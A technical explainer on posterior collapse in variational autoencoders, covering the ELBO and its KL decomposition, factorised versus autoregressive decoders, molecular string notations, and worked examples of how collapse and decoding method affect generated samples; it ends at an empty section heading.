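# Posterior collapse in variational autoencoders and what it does to generated samples

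## How a variational autoencoder learns and generates

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress data into short vectors of numbers and to generate new data from random vectors of the same kind. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on images of handwritten digits and faces. Other researchers soon applied it to sentences and molecules. Training can end with the vectors unused, a failure known as posterior collapse. Its effect on the generated data depends on how the generating network works.

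### Encoder, decoder and prior

An ordinary autoencoder also has an encoder, which turns a data item x, such as a sentence, into a vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into a sentence. Training only pushes the output towards the input. As the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, nothing stops the vectors from forming isolated clusters, and a point in the empty space between clusters decodes to nonsense. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points on a path between the vectors for "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", and one point came out as "horses are to buy any animal".

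The encoder in a VAE outputs a probability distribution over vectors, written q(z|x), instead of a single vector. This distribution is usually a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ in each dimension of z. During training, one vector is drawn from it by computing μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Because the randomness comes from ε, gradients can pass back through μ and σ to the encoder.

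The vector z is the latent code, called "latent" because it never appears in the data. The decoder, p(x|z), also outputs a distribution, over data items. The prior, p(z), is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Codes can be fairly large. *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues, 2016) used 196-dimensional codes for a set of 250,000 drug-like molecules.

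### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The training objective is based on ideas from information theory. Suppose x is a fair coin toss and z is a noisy record of it that matches the toss three times in four.

- Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures uncertainty. For the toss it is 1 bit.
- KL divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) under q. It measures how far q lies from p and is zero only when they are the same. Given the toss, the record has probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, which lie 0.19 bits from an even split.
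- Mutual information is the drop in the entropy of x that comes from knowing z. Here the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the record carries 0.19 bits about the toss.

The value 0.19 appears twice because mutual information equals the average divergence between the distribution of z given x and the distribution of z overall. VAE formulas generally use natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

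### The training objective

Ideally, training would raise the probability p(x) that the model gives to each training item. Kingma and Welling (2019) show in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that raising the average of log p(x) is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution, so training should make generated items resemble the training data. The divergence in this direction penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a real item, but only slightly for giving some probability to items that never occur.

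Computing p(x) means adding up p(x|z)p(z) over every possible code, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. The way round this starts from Bayes' rule. For a given decoder and prior, the rule fixes a true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced x. The encoder's q(z|x) is an approximation to it, hence its other name, the approximate posterior. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and averaging over codes from the encoder gives

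$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)).$$

Nobody can compute the last divergence, because it contains the true posterior, but it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a quantity that cannot exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

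The expectation is the reconstruction term, which rewards the decoder for giving high probability to x when it receives a code drawn from x's own distribution. As Bowman and colleagues point out, training with this term alone would shrink every σ towards zero, and the model would become an ordinary autoencoder. The subtracted divergence is the KL term, which rewards the encoder for staying close to the prior and, without the reconstruction term, would give every input the same distribution of codes.

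For one Gaussian dimension and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The KL term is a sum over latent dimensions, and a dimension contributes zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Placing an input at μ = 1 with σ = 0.5 in one dimension adds 0.82 nats to the KL term, so it raises the ELBO only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 0.82 nats.

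Averaged over the training set, the KL term (also called the rate) splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here I(x;z) is the mutual information between inputs and their codes, and q(z) is the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes from encoding the whole training set. The last divergence cannot be negative, so the average KL term is an upper bound on the information that codes carry about inputs.

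### Reconstruction and generation

People use a trained VAE for reconstruction and generation. To reconstruct an item x, they encode it as a distribution q(z|x), then decode either the mean or a random draw from that distribution. They can compare the output with the original, so the score can be as simple as reconstruction accuracy, the share of inputs reproduced exactly. To generate an item, they draw z from the prior and decode it without using the encoder. The output is called a prior sample.

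A prior sample has no original, so the only check is to compare a collection of samples with the training data. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues compared 8,728 molecules decoded from random points with their training data, using a score for how hard a molecule is to synthesise. The decoded molecules averaged 3.18 and the training data 3.05, while molecules from a genetic algorithm with hand-written rules averaged 3.80. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because collections with similar averages can differ in many other ways, and the group's procedure discarded outputs that did not describe a possible molecule.

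A model that is good at either reconstruction or generation may be bad at the other. An ordinary autoencoder may reconstruct its inputs well but produce nonsense from random vectors. A VAE can have a milder form of this problem if its aggregate posterior differs from the prior, because the codes used for generation then include ones that the decoder rarely received in training.

### Molecules as strings

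Much of the work on VAEs for discrete data concerns molecules. A molecule is naturally a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Leaving out hydrogens, the graph of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has two carbons and two oxygens. One carbon has single bonds to the other carbon and one oxygen, and a double bond to the other oxygen.

SMILES, a notation from 1988, writes this graph as `CC(=O)O`. Letters stand for atoms, `=` marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and hydrogens are omitted. Matching digits mark two atoms that bond to close a ring, so benzene is `C1=CC=CC=C1`. Starting from the other end of acetic acid gives `OC(=O)C`, which is also correct. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (Krenn, Ai and colleagues, 2022) lists this lack of uniqueness among the weaknesses of SMILES, although software can convert strings to a standard form.

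A larger weakness is fragility. A token is one unit of a string, here a single character, and one wrong token can make the whole string invalid. Without its closing parenthesis, acetic acid becomes `CC(=OO`, which describes no graph. With an oxygen in place of the second carbon, it becomes `CO(=O)O`, which describes a graph whose central oxygen has four bonds, although a neutral oxygen can form only two. Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023), in *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library*, call the first kind of error syntactic and the second semantic. Some errors still produce a valid string but for the wrong molecule, such as `CC(=O)N`, which is acetamide.

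SMILES strings are fragile because tokens that have to agree can be far apart. Each opening parenthesis needs a closing one, each ring digit needs a matching digit, and the number of bonds on an atom depends on what comes before and after it. In *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)*, Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2019) changed random symbols in the SMILES string of the drug MDMA. They found that 9.9% of the strings were still valid after one change and 1.1% after three.

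The same paper introduced SELFIES, a notation in which every sequence of symbols gives a valid molecule. Lo and colleagues write acetic acid as `[O][C][=Branch1][C][=O][=C]`. The symbol after `[=Branch1]` gives the length of the branch, so the notation doesn't need a closing parenthesis, which a model could omit. The final `[=C]` stands for a carbon with a double bond, but the carbon it attaches to has only one bond left, so the rules reduce the double bond to a single one. Because random SELFIES strings are also valid, valid output is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

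### Factorised and autoregressive decoders

A decoder for strings has to give a probability to a whole sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on. A factorised decoder treats every position as independent once the code is known:

$$p(x|z) = \prod_t p(x_t|z).$$

An autoregressive decoder predicts each token from the code and all earlier tokens:

$$p(x|z) = \prod_t p(x_t|x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z).$$

Suppose a code leaves two strings equally likely, `CC(=O)O` for acetic acid and `CCCCCCO` for hexanol, which differ in positions three to six. At each of these positions, a factorised decoder can only give each of the two candidate characters a probability of one half. Sampling the positions independently then produces sixteen equally likely strings. Eight have an unmatched parenthesis, and one more, `CCC=OCO`, has an oxygen with three bonds. The remaining seven are valid, including the original two.

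An autoregressive decoder avoids the problem. After `CC`, it assigns equal probability to `(` and `C`, and the token it samples determines the rest of the string. It therefore generates acetic acid half the time and hexanol the other half.

If the code had specified a single string, the factorised decoder would also have produced it correctly. That decoder can represent dependence between positions only through the code, whereas an autoregressive decoder can also use the earlier tokens. Without the code z, the autoregressive formula reduces to an ordinary language model.

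Both types also exist for images. For black-and-white pictures, Kingma and Welling used a decoder that treats the pixels as independent of one another given the code. PixelVAE, which Shirvani (2026) includes in the survey *Image Generation Models*, predicts each pixel from the code and the pixels before it.

### Training and running an autoregressive decoder

During training, an autoregressive decoder normally receives the true earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it learns to predict the fourth token of `CC(=O)O`, it receives `CC(`, even if it predicted `C` as the third token. The true prefix may already contain much of the information the decoder needs, so accurate prediction under teacher forcing does not show that the information came from the code.

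In free-running decoding, the decoder has no true string as input and uses its own earlier outputs instead. A mistake then becomes part of the input for every later step, and the decoder may receive a prefix unlike any in its training data. Even if each prediction in a 40-token string has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole string is right only 67% of the time. A factorised decoder takes no earlier tokens as input, so the distinction between using true tokens and using its own outputs does not apply to it.

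Free-running decoding still needs a rule for choosing tokens from their probabilities. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Suppose that after `CC` the parenthesis has a probability of 60% and the token that leads to hexanol has 40%. Sampling would return hexanol in 40% of runs, and greedy decoding would never return it. Only sampling draws from p(x|z), the distribution learned in training.

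The decoding method also determines where variety in the output can come from. Sampling can produce different strings from one code. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues repeatedly decoded the code of an approved drug and obtained several molecules, though for most codes one molecule dominated. Greedy decoding always returns the same string for the same code, so variety among greedy outputs must come from differences between codes. Bowman and colleagues drew codes from the prior, decoded them greedily and still obtained diverse, well-formed sentences, so the output of that model's decoder depended on the code.

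## What posterior collapse is

Posterior collapse is the state in which the encoder gives every input the same distribution over codes, and that distribution is the prior:

$$q(z|x) = p(z) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

With a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, complete posterior collapse means μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension for every input. The codes for acetic acid and benzene then come from the same distribution, so they don't help the decoder reconstruct either molecule. The KL term is zero only in this state.

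The definition does not specify how good the model is. In *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*, Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) prove that a collapsed model can match the data distribution exactly if the independence assumptions built into its decoder hold for the data. An autoregressive decoder makes no such assumptions, so a collapsed model that uses one can in principle always match the distribution.

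### Encoder-side and model-side collapse

A VAE has two posteriors, the encoder's q(z|x) and the true posterior p(z|x), and either can equal the prior. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny et al., 2019) defines posterior collapse as a local optimum of training in which both equal the prior. It uses "inference collapse" when q(z|x) equals the prior and "model collapse" when p(z|x) does, in each case whether or not the other does. Encoder-side collapse and model-side collapse are safer names, because "model collapse" now usually means the decay of models trained on their own outputs.

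Model-side collapse is really a property of the decoder. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)} = \frac{p(x|z)}{p(x)}.$$

The left side equals 1 for every x and z exactly when p(x|z) = p(x), so the decoder outputs the same distribution over items whatever code it receives. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) relates this to an older statistical idea, non-identifiability. Every code gives the training data the same likelihood, so the data provide no evidence for one code over another.

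At a training optimum, the two kinds of collapse normally occur together. If the decoder ignores the code, the reconstruction term is the same for every encoder, so the ELBO is highest when the KL term is zero, which means the encoder outputs only the prior. If the encoder outputs only the prior, the decoder receives codes unrelated to x. Some fixed code must then reconstruct the training set at least as well as random codes do on average, so a decoder that ignored its input and always used that code would do at least as well.

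Before full collapse, the encoder's approximate posterior can differ from the model's true posterior. Junxian He and colleagues trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code on synthetic sequences of ten tokens and tracked the means of both posteriors for 500 validation sequences. All the means started at zero. The true posteriors' means then spread out while the encoder's stayed at zero, so the decoder had begun to respond to the code although the encoder was still putting no information about the input into it. Later the true posteriors returned to the prior, and the model ended in full collapse.

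### Near collapse and partial collapse

Trained networks seldom match the prior exactly, so a definition for practical use needs a tolerance. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, say that latent dimension i has (ε, δ)-collapsed if

$$\Pr_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_i|x)\,\|\,p(z_i)) < \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here ε is the divergence below which a dimension counts as matching the prior, and δ is the share of inputs that may exceed it. Lucas and colleagues set δ to 0.01. With ε at 0.01 nats, a dimension with σ = 1 has collapsed if its mean stays within about 0.14 of zero for at least 99% of inputs. Because small divergences add up, every dimension in a 200-dimensional code could pass this test while the KL term for a typical input was almost 2 nats.

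Other definitions apply the tolerance differently. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* uses a single tolerance for the whole code. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, let it vary with the input, arguing that some inputs need much more information from the code than others.

Lucas and colleagues define collapse for each dimension separately because it is often partial. *λ-VAE* (2026) likewise describes the encoder's distribution as converging to the prior "partially or fully". In partial collapse, the latent dimensions fall into three groups:

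- A passive dimension has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every input. In the definition from *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), the decoder also ignores it.
- An active dimension has a standard deviation far below 1, so the value that the decoder receives stays close to the encoder's mean.
- A mixed dimension is active for some inputs and passive for others. One that recorded the position of a side branch, for example, might be active only for branched molecules.

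Even when most dimensions are passive, the rest can be far from the prior. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200-dimensional codes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one setting, about 90% of the dimensions collapsed, but the KL term averaged 28.8 nats.

A passive dimension may also retain a little information about the input. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, found that the encoder means of collapsed dimensions could still predict properties of an image after a correction for how little the means varied. However, the decoder receives a noisy draw, which contains almost none of this information. In the most collapsed dimensions, the means varied with a standard deviation of about 0.006. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, a bound in the same paper limits the information in the draw to ½ ln(1 + 0.006²), or about 0.00002 nats.

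### What the KL term contains

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, derived the split of the average KL term into mutual information and the mismatch between q(z) and the prior, and *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) gives a short version of the proof. It begins by multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

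Averaging both sides over training items x and codes z drawn from q(z|x) turns the left side into the average KL term. The first term on the right becomes the average divergence between the codes of one item and the codes of all items, which is the mutual information I(x;z). The last term depends only on z. Picking a random training item and then a random code for it is the same as drawing from q(z), so this term becomes KL(q(z)‖p(z)), the mismatch.

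Neither part can be negative, so both must be zero when the KL term is zero. The codes then carry no information about the inputs, and the aggregate posterior equals the prior.

A positive KL term is harder to interpret, because it could come from either part. Suppose an encoder gives every input a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in a single dimension. The codes carry no information, since every input has the same distribution, but the KL term is 0.5 nats, so by the exact definition the encoder has not collapsed. He and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained on Yelp reviews and gradually raised the weight of the KL term. Early in training, the KL term grew while the mutual information stayed small.

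Hoffman and Johnson measured both parts on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The mutual information cannot exceed the amount needed to identify one of the N training items, which is ln N, or 11.00 nats for MNIST.

| Latent dimensions | KL term (nats) | Mutual information | Mismatch with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

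With ten dimensions the information was within 0.2 nats of the limit, so a code nearly always identified its image. Going from two dimensions to ten added almost 12 nats to the KL term, and more than two thirds of that was mismatch.

### Problems that resemble posterior collapse

**Mode collapse** means that a generator produces only some of the kinds of item in its training data, such as only molecules without rings when half the training molecules have them. The term is best known from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce items that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Mode collapse differs from posterior collapse, which is a loss of the link between inputs and codes. A generator with mode collapse may still respond strongly to its code within the narrow range it covers, while a VAE with posterior collapse may cover the full range if its decoder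 is autoregressive and samples its tokens. The two can sound alike because Song and colleagues describe posterior collapse as something that "reduces the diversity of generated samples".

**Prior mismatch** occurs when the prior gives substantial probability to regions that hold few or no codes of training items. On the poster for their paper, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) warn of large "gaps or holes" in the aggregate posterior and expect them to get worse with more dimensions, because many small clusters of codes have to fill a much larger space. A code drawn from a gap may decode to a malformed item. Full encoder-side collapse rules out prior mismatch because it makes the aggregate posterior equal to the prior. A VAE with excellent reconstructions but nonsensical prior samples therefore probably has nearly the opposite problem to posterior collapse.

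**Memorisation** means that the model reproduces training items instead of generating new ones. This can happen through the code, when each small region of the latent space decodes to one training item. High mutual information is not enough to show this. The near-maximal values that Hoffman and Johnson measured show only that different images had different codes, which can also be true of a model that generalises well. An autoregressive decoder can also memorise strings in its weights and produce them without using the code, in which case the model has both memorised and collapsed.

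**Decay from training on generated data** happens over a series of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. Rare items disappear by chance. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 37% of samples of 1,000 items, and training a model on one of those samples provides no evidence that the item exists. Posterior collapse can happen in a single model, even when all the training data are real. Any model in such a series may or may not have posterior collapse.

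The KL term, the reconstructions and the prior samples help to separate these cases:

| Problem | KL term | Reconstructions | Prior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior collapse | Zero or close to it | Unrelated to the particular input | Good or bad depending on the decoder, with no influence from the code |
| Mode collapse | Often well above zero | Good for the kinds of item that the model covers, poor for others | Whole kinds of item missing |
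| Prior mismatch | Well above zero | Often good | Some good, some malformed |
| Memorisation through the code | High, with information near ln N | Almost exact for training items, worse for new ones | Many copies of training items |
| Memorisation in the decoder alone | Zero or close to it | Unrelated to the particular input | Many copies of training items |
| Training on generated data | Any value | Worse for rare real items with each generation | Less varied with each generation |

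### An informative encoder with a decoder that ignores it

Suppose the encoder gives each molecule a distinctive code, but the decoder's output does not depend on the code. The KL term and the mutual information are both positive, so there is no encoder-side collapse, but model-side collapse is complete. Prior samples are the same as those of a decoder that has no code. Because generation does not use the encoder, the model-side definition is the one that matters for questions about generated samples.

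Ordinary training discourages this state, because the encoder could bring the KL term to zero without making reconstruction any worse. The risk is greater when training directly rewards informative codes. In *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse*, Menon, Blei and Vondrick (2022) added a reward for codes that a classifier could match to their inputs. On a set of texts from Yahoo, the standard VAE had zero mutual information and a held-out loss of 328.9 (lower is better). One version of the reward raised the information to 3.3 nats but worsened the loss to 338.9. Another reached 2.8 nats and improved the loss slightly, to 328.2. These figures show that more informative codes can come with a worse model of the data, though not that any of the decoders ignored the code.

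Menon and colleagues distinguish the mutual information between items and codes under the encoder from that under the decoder and prior. Their method must generate samples to estimate the second quantity, which is slow for an autoregressive decoder, so they worked with the first. The encoder's KL term can be a poor substitute for the decoder's information. For training methods that average over several codes per input, Melis and colleagues call the term a highly biased estimate of how far the true posterior is from the prior.

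### More dimensions than the data need

A VAE can have more latent dimensions than the data require. Clapham and colleagues found that a VAE with ten latent dimensions used all ten on MNIST. With 128 dimensions, all but about 11 collapsed. This fits the definition of partial collapse, on a large scale, but the number of dimensions in use hardly changed, so the collapse looks like a sensible response to surplus capacity.

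The share of collapsed dimensions is therefore a poor measure of harm. Lucas and colleagues varied the decoder's noise variance in their 200-dimensional MNIST models and compared the resulting ELBOs, where higher is better. The best model scored −1011 with 48% of its dimensions collapsed. A model with 90% collapsed scored −1098, and one with none collapsed scored −2091, even after the group adjusted each model's noise variance to suit what it had learned. It is more useful to test whether removing the collapsed dimensions makes the model worse. Clapham and colleagues cite an early test of this kind, in which removing the inactive dimensions changed the log-likelihood of test data by less than 0.06 nats.

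### A decoder that already has the information

In a conditional VAE the decoder receives some extra information c along with the code, such as a class label or a chemical formula. The prior may depend on it too, as p(z|c). Collapse then has to mean that the encoder's distribution equals p(z|c), and the split of the KL term changes accordingly. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves that

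$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|c)) = I(x;z|c) + \mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z|c)\,\|\,p(z|c)),$$

where q(z|c) is the aggregate posterior for the items that share the condition c. A KL term of zero now rules out only information beyond what c already provides. The code may still reveal c itself, because the prior puts it there. Clapham and colleagues found this in models with conditional priors, where they could read the class label from nearly every collapsed dimension.

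How much information a collapsed code loses depends on how much c leaves undetermined about x. If c is the complete graph of a molecule and x is its SMILES string in standard form, c determines x, so I(x;z|c) is zero for every encoder and a KL term of zero is the right result. If c is only the formula C₂H₄O₂, the molecule could be acetic acid, methyl formate or glycolaldehyde. If the three are equally likely, a code could carry up to ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information about which one it is. A collapsed code carries none of this information, so the decoder cannot determine which of the three to reconstruct.

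## What a collapsed model's samples say about the training data

Several papers describe posterior collapse as harmful to generation. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Re-balancing Variational Autoencoder Loss for Molecule Sequence Generation*, write that it leads to molecules of low diversity that have little to do with their latent codes. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) describes a collapsed sequence model as "a deterministic predictor". A stronger version of the claim is that samples from a collapsed model are uninformative about the training data. The argument for it has four premises:

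1. The code is independent of the input.
2. The decoder therefore learns to ignore the code.
3. All samples therefore come from one fixed distribution, p(x).
4. That distribution is far from the distribution of the training data.

The first three premises hold for any VAE whose training ends in full collapse. The fourth does not follow from them. Whether it is true depends on the decoder, the data and the decoding method.

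### Why the decoder stops using the code

Independence of code and input is simply what full encoder-side collapse means. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) concludes that the decoder then has "no other choice but to ignore the latent codes". Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, gives a proof. When the encoder has collapsed, the codes that the decoder receives for x come from the prior, so the reconstruction term satisfies

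$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\log p(x|z)] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[p(x|z)] = \log p(x).$$

The KL term is zero, so the left side is the ELBO for x. The right side is the ELBO of a decoder that gives x the probability p(x) for every code. The two sides are equal only if p(x|z) is constant in z, except on a set of codes with zero probability under the prior.

Suppose a decoder gives a training string a probability of 0.9 for half of all codes and 0.1 for the other half. Its average log-probability is −1.20 nats. A decoder that ignored the code and always gave the string a probability of 0.5 would average −0.69 nats. Varying the output with the code lowers the average by 0.51 nats here because the variation is unrelated to which string the decoder has to reconstruct.

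The proof needs a change for factorised decoders, which may be unable to represent p(x) because an average of factorised distributions is usually not factorised. This can be fixed by applying the inequality to each token separately and replacing p(xₜ|z) with its average over codes. The new decoder is still factorised, ignores the code and scores at least as well as the old one. The same replacement works for an autoregressive decoder if the average over codes is taken with the earlier tokens held fixed.

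This result applies to a decoder that has fully adapted to a collapsed encoder. Midway through training, as in the run that He and colleagues tracked, a decoder can respond to codes that carry no information about the input, so samples drawn from the prior still vary with the code.

### One distribution for every code

The prior samples of any VAE come from one fixed distribution, p(x). A model that uses its code builds p(x) by mixing many different distributions, one for each code. In a collapsed model, the decoder ignores the code, so these distributions are all the same and each equals p(x). Whether the decoder uses the code doesn't determine whether p(x) resembles the training data.

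In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) give an example in which a collapsed model and one that hasn't collapsed have the same p(x). Their model has a latent variable with two values and a flexible network that generates the data. The data are 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. In one maximum-likelihood solution, each value of the variable generates one cluster. In another, each value generates both clusters, so the variable has no effect and its posterior equals the prior. Samples from the two solutions have the same distribution, so nobody could tell from them which model had collapsed.

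*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) notes that a collapsed text VAE "simply becomes a language model". Samples from a good language model contain a lot of information about its training text, even though the model has no latent code.

Collapse does make reconstructions useless, since they come from p(x) just as prior samples do. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, trained VAEs with an autoregressive image decoder on the handwritten digits of MNIST and varied the weight of the KL term:

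| Weight of the KL term | KL term (nats) | Reconstructions | Prior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | Unrelated to the input (an 8 became a 3) | Good |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | Same digit and stroke width, different details | Very good |
| 0.1 | 156 | Nearly exact | Very poor |

The group judged the images by eye, so the table cannot support fine distinctions. Still, the collapsed model generated much better digits than the model with the most informative codes, so bad samples are not evidence of posterior collapse. In *dp VAEs*, Bhalodia, Lee and Elhabian (2019) attribute poor samples like the second model's to prior mismatch, which they demonstrated on points that form two crescents.

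In 209 training runs on MNIST with 12 architectures, Alemi and colleagues found that models without an autoregressive decoder failed systematically at the lowest values of the KL term.

### Strings of equal bits

Suppose the training data are strings of n bits that are either all 0 or all 1, each with probability one half. For n = 10, the only strings are `0000000000` and `1111111111`. Any single position looks like a fair coin toss, but any one bit determines all the others.

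A factorised decoder that uses its code can generate this distribution by outputting all 1s when a one-dimensional code is positive and all 0s when it is negative. A standard Gaussian prior makes each sign equally likely.

After collapse, the decoder has to use the same probabilities for every string. Let rₜ be its distribution for position t, and let H stand for entropy under the training distribution. The divergence from the data to the decoder's distribution is

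$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\text{data}}\,\Big\|\,\prod_t r_t\Big) = \Big[\sum_t H(x_t) - H(x)\Big] + \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x_t)\,\|\,r_t\big).$$

The last sum is zero when the decoder matches the frequency of each bit at each position, so the best collapsed factorised decoder gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each at every position. No choice of rₜ can reduce the part in square brackets, which is the total correlation, a measure of dependence that *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) traces to Watanabe (1960). *ParallelBench* (2025) derives the same kind of lower bound for language models that generate several tokens at once, independently of one another.

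In the example, each position has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the whole string. The total correlation is therefore n − 1 bits. The decoder generates all 2ⁿ strings with equal probability, but only two of them can occur in the data, so the probability that a sample is one of those two is 2¹⁻ⁿ.

| String length n | Share of samples that are possible strings | Divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
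| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 4 bits |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 9 bits |
| 40 | 1 in about 550 billion | 39 bits |

With n = 10, a batch of 1,000 samples contains on average about two strings that can occur in the training data, and there is a 14% chance that it contains none. Simple checks would not reveal the problem, because each position is 1 in about half the samples and the average number of 1s per string is five, as in the training data. However, about a quarter of the samples contain exactly five 1s, which never happens in the data.

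The figure of 9 bits also understates the problem in one respect, because it measures only the divergence from the data to the model, which is the direction that matters in training. The divergence from the model to the data is infinite, because the model gives some probability to strings that never occur. For models that generate tokens in parallel, *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) relates the first divergence to how much dependence the model ignores on average, and the second to how often and how badly independent sampling produces implausible combinations.

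### How much the data matter

Equal bits are the worst case for a collapsed factorised decoder. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026) bounds the total correlation using the fact that a string is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain position. For n fair bits, the bound is n − 1 bits, which is the value in the example.

Independent coin tosses have the same single-position frequencies as the equal bits, but their total correlation is zero. The proof by Melis and colleagues therefore implies that a collapsed factorised decoder can reproduce their distribution exactly.

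Most real data lie between these extremes. Suppose 90% of the ten-bit training strings are all 1s and 10% are all 0s. The best collapsed factorised decoder outputs 1 with a probability of 0.9 at each position. About 35% of its samples are strings that occur in the training data, and the divergence is 4.2 bits. The samples are a poor guide to the training distribution, but they correctly show that 1s are much more common than 0s.

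An autoregressive decoder can match the original equal-bit data without using the latent code. It makes the first bit 1 with probability one half, then repeats that bit to the end of the string. If it samples its tokens, about 500 of every 1,000 strings are all 0s and the rest are all 1s. The model's divergence from the data is zero even though it has fully collapsed.

A collapsed autoregressive decoder can still match the data, but whether it does depends on what it has learned. If each bit after the first repeats the previous one with probability 0.99, 91% of ten-bit samples are strings that can occur in the data. If the decoder has learned nothing about the dependence between bits, its samples are as bad as those of the factorised decoder.

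### Greedy decoding

The decoders discussed so far sample their tokens. Polykovskiy and Vetrov (2020) point out in *Deterministic Decoding for Discrete Data in Variational Autoencoders* that under greedy decoding, the latent code is the only source of variation. A collapsed decoder ignores that code, so it returns the same string every time.

Suppose the trained autoregressive decoder assigns a probability of 0.501 to the first bit being 1. Greedy decoding then always returns ten 1s. Each output is a possible string, but half of the training distribution never appears. The learned distribution is still almost perfect, and sampling from it would produce the missing strings.

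With greedy decoding, a collapsed factorised decoder also returns a single string, but probably an impossible one. Small training errors would push each position's probability of a 1 slightly above or below one half, and greedy decoding would round it to 1 or 0. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, all ten positions have a 1 in 512 chance of agreeing. Otherwise the output is a fixed mixture such as `0110100010`. In the version with 90% 1s, greedy decoding returns ten 1s, which is a possible string, whereas sampling usually produces an impossible one.

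Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, observed the same effect in a VAE for English sentences. They trained it on the Penn Treebank without any measure against collapse, and the KL term fell to 0.0. Greedy decoding from different random codes always gave the same sentence, about a company that expected to report a certain net income. Sampling gave varied and mostly sensible sentences.

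The few printed samples are weak evidence about the whole distribution. Perplexity is a better measure, and it is lower when a model gives real text higher probability. The collapsed VAE scored 105.7 on held-out sentences, slightly better than the 107.1 of an ordinary language model with a similar decoder. VAEs that used their codes scored between 100.8 and 103.7. A second collapsed VAE, trained with some of the earlier words hidden from the decoder, scored 102.5, which is within that range. Using the code was therefore associated with a modest gain at most.

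Nucleus sampling falls between greedy decoding and full sampling. It draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Suppose each training string is either all 0s or all 1s, and the threshold is 0.9. A collapsed autoregressive decoder still generates both kinds of string when they are equally common. But if 95% of the training strings are all 1s, the first bit is always 1, so the decoder never generates an all-0 string. A rare kind of item can therefore be missing from the samples even though the model has learned its probability correctly.

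### Four meanings of "informative"

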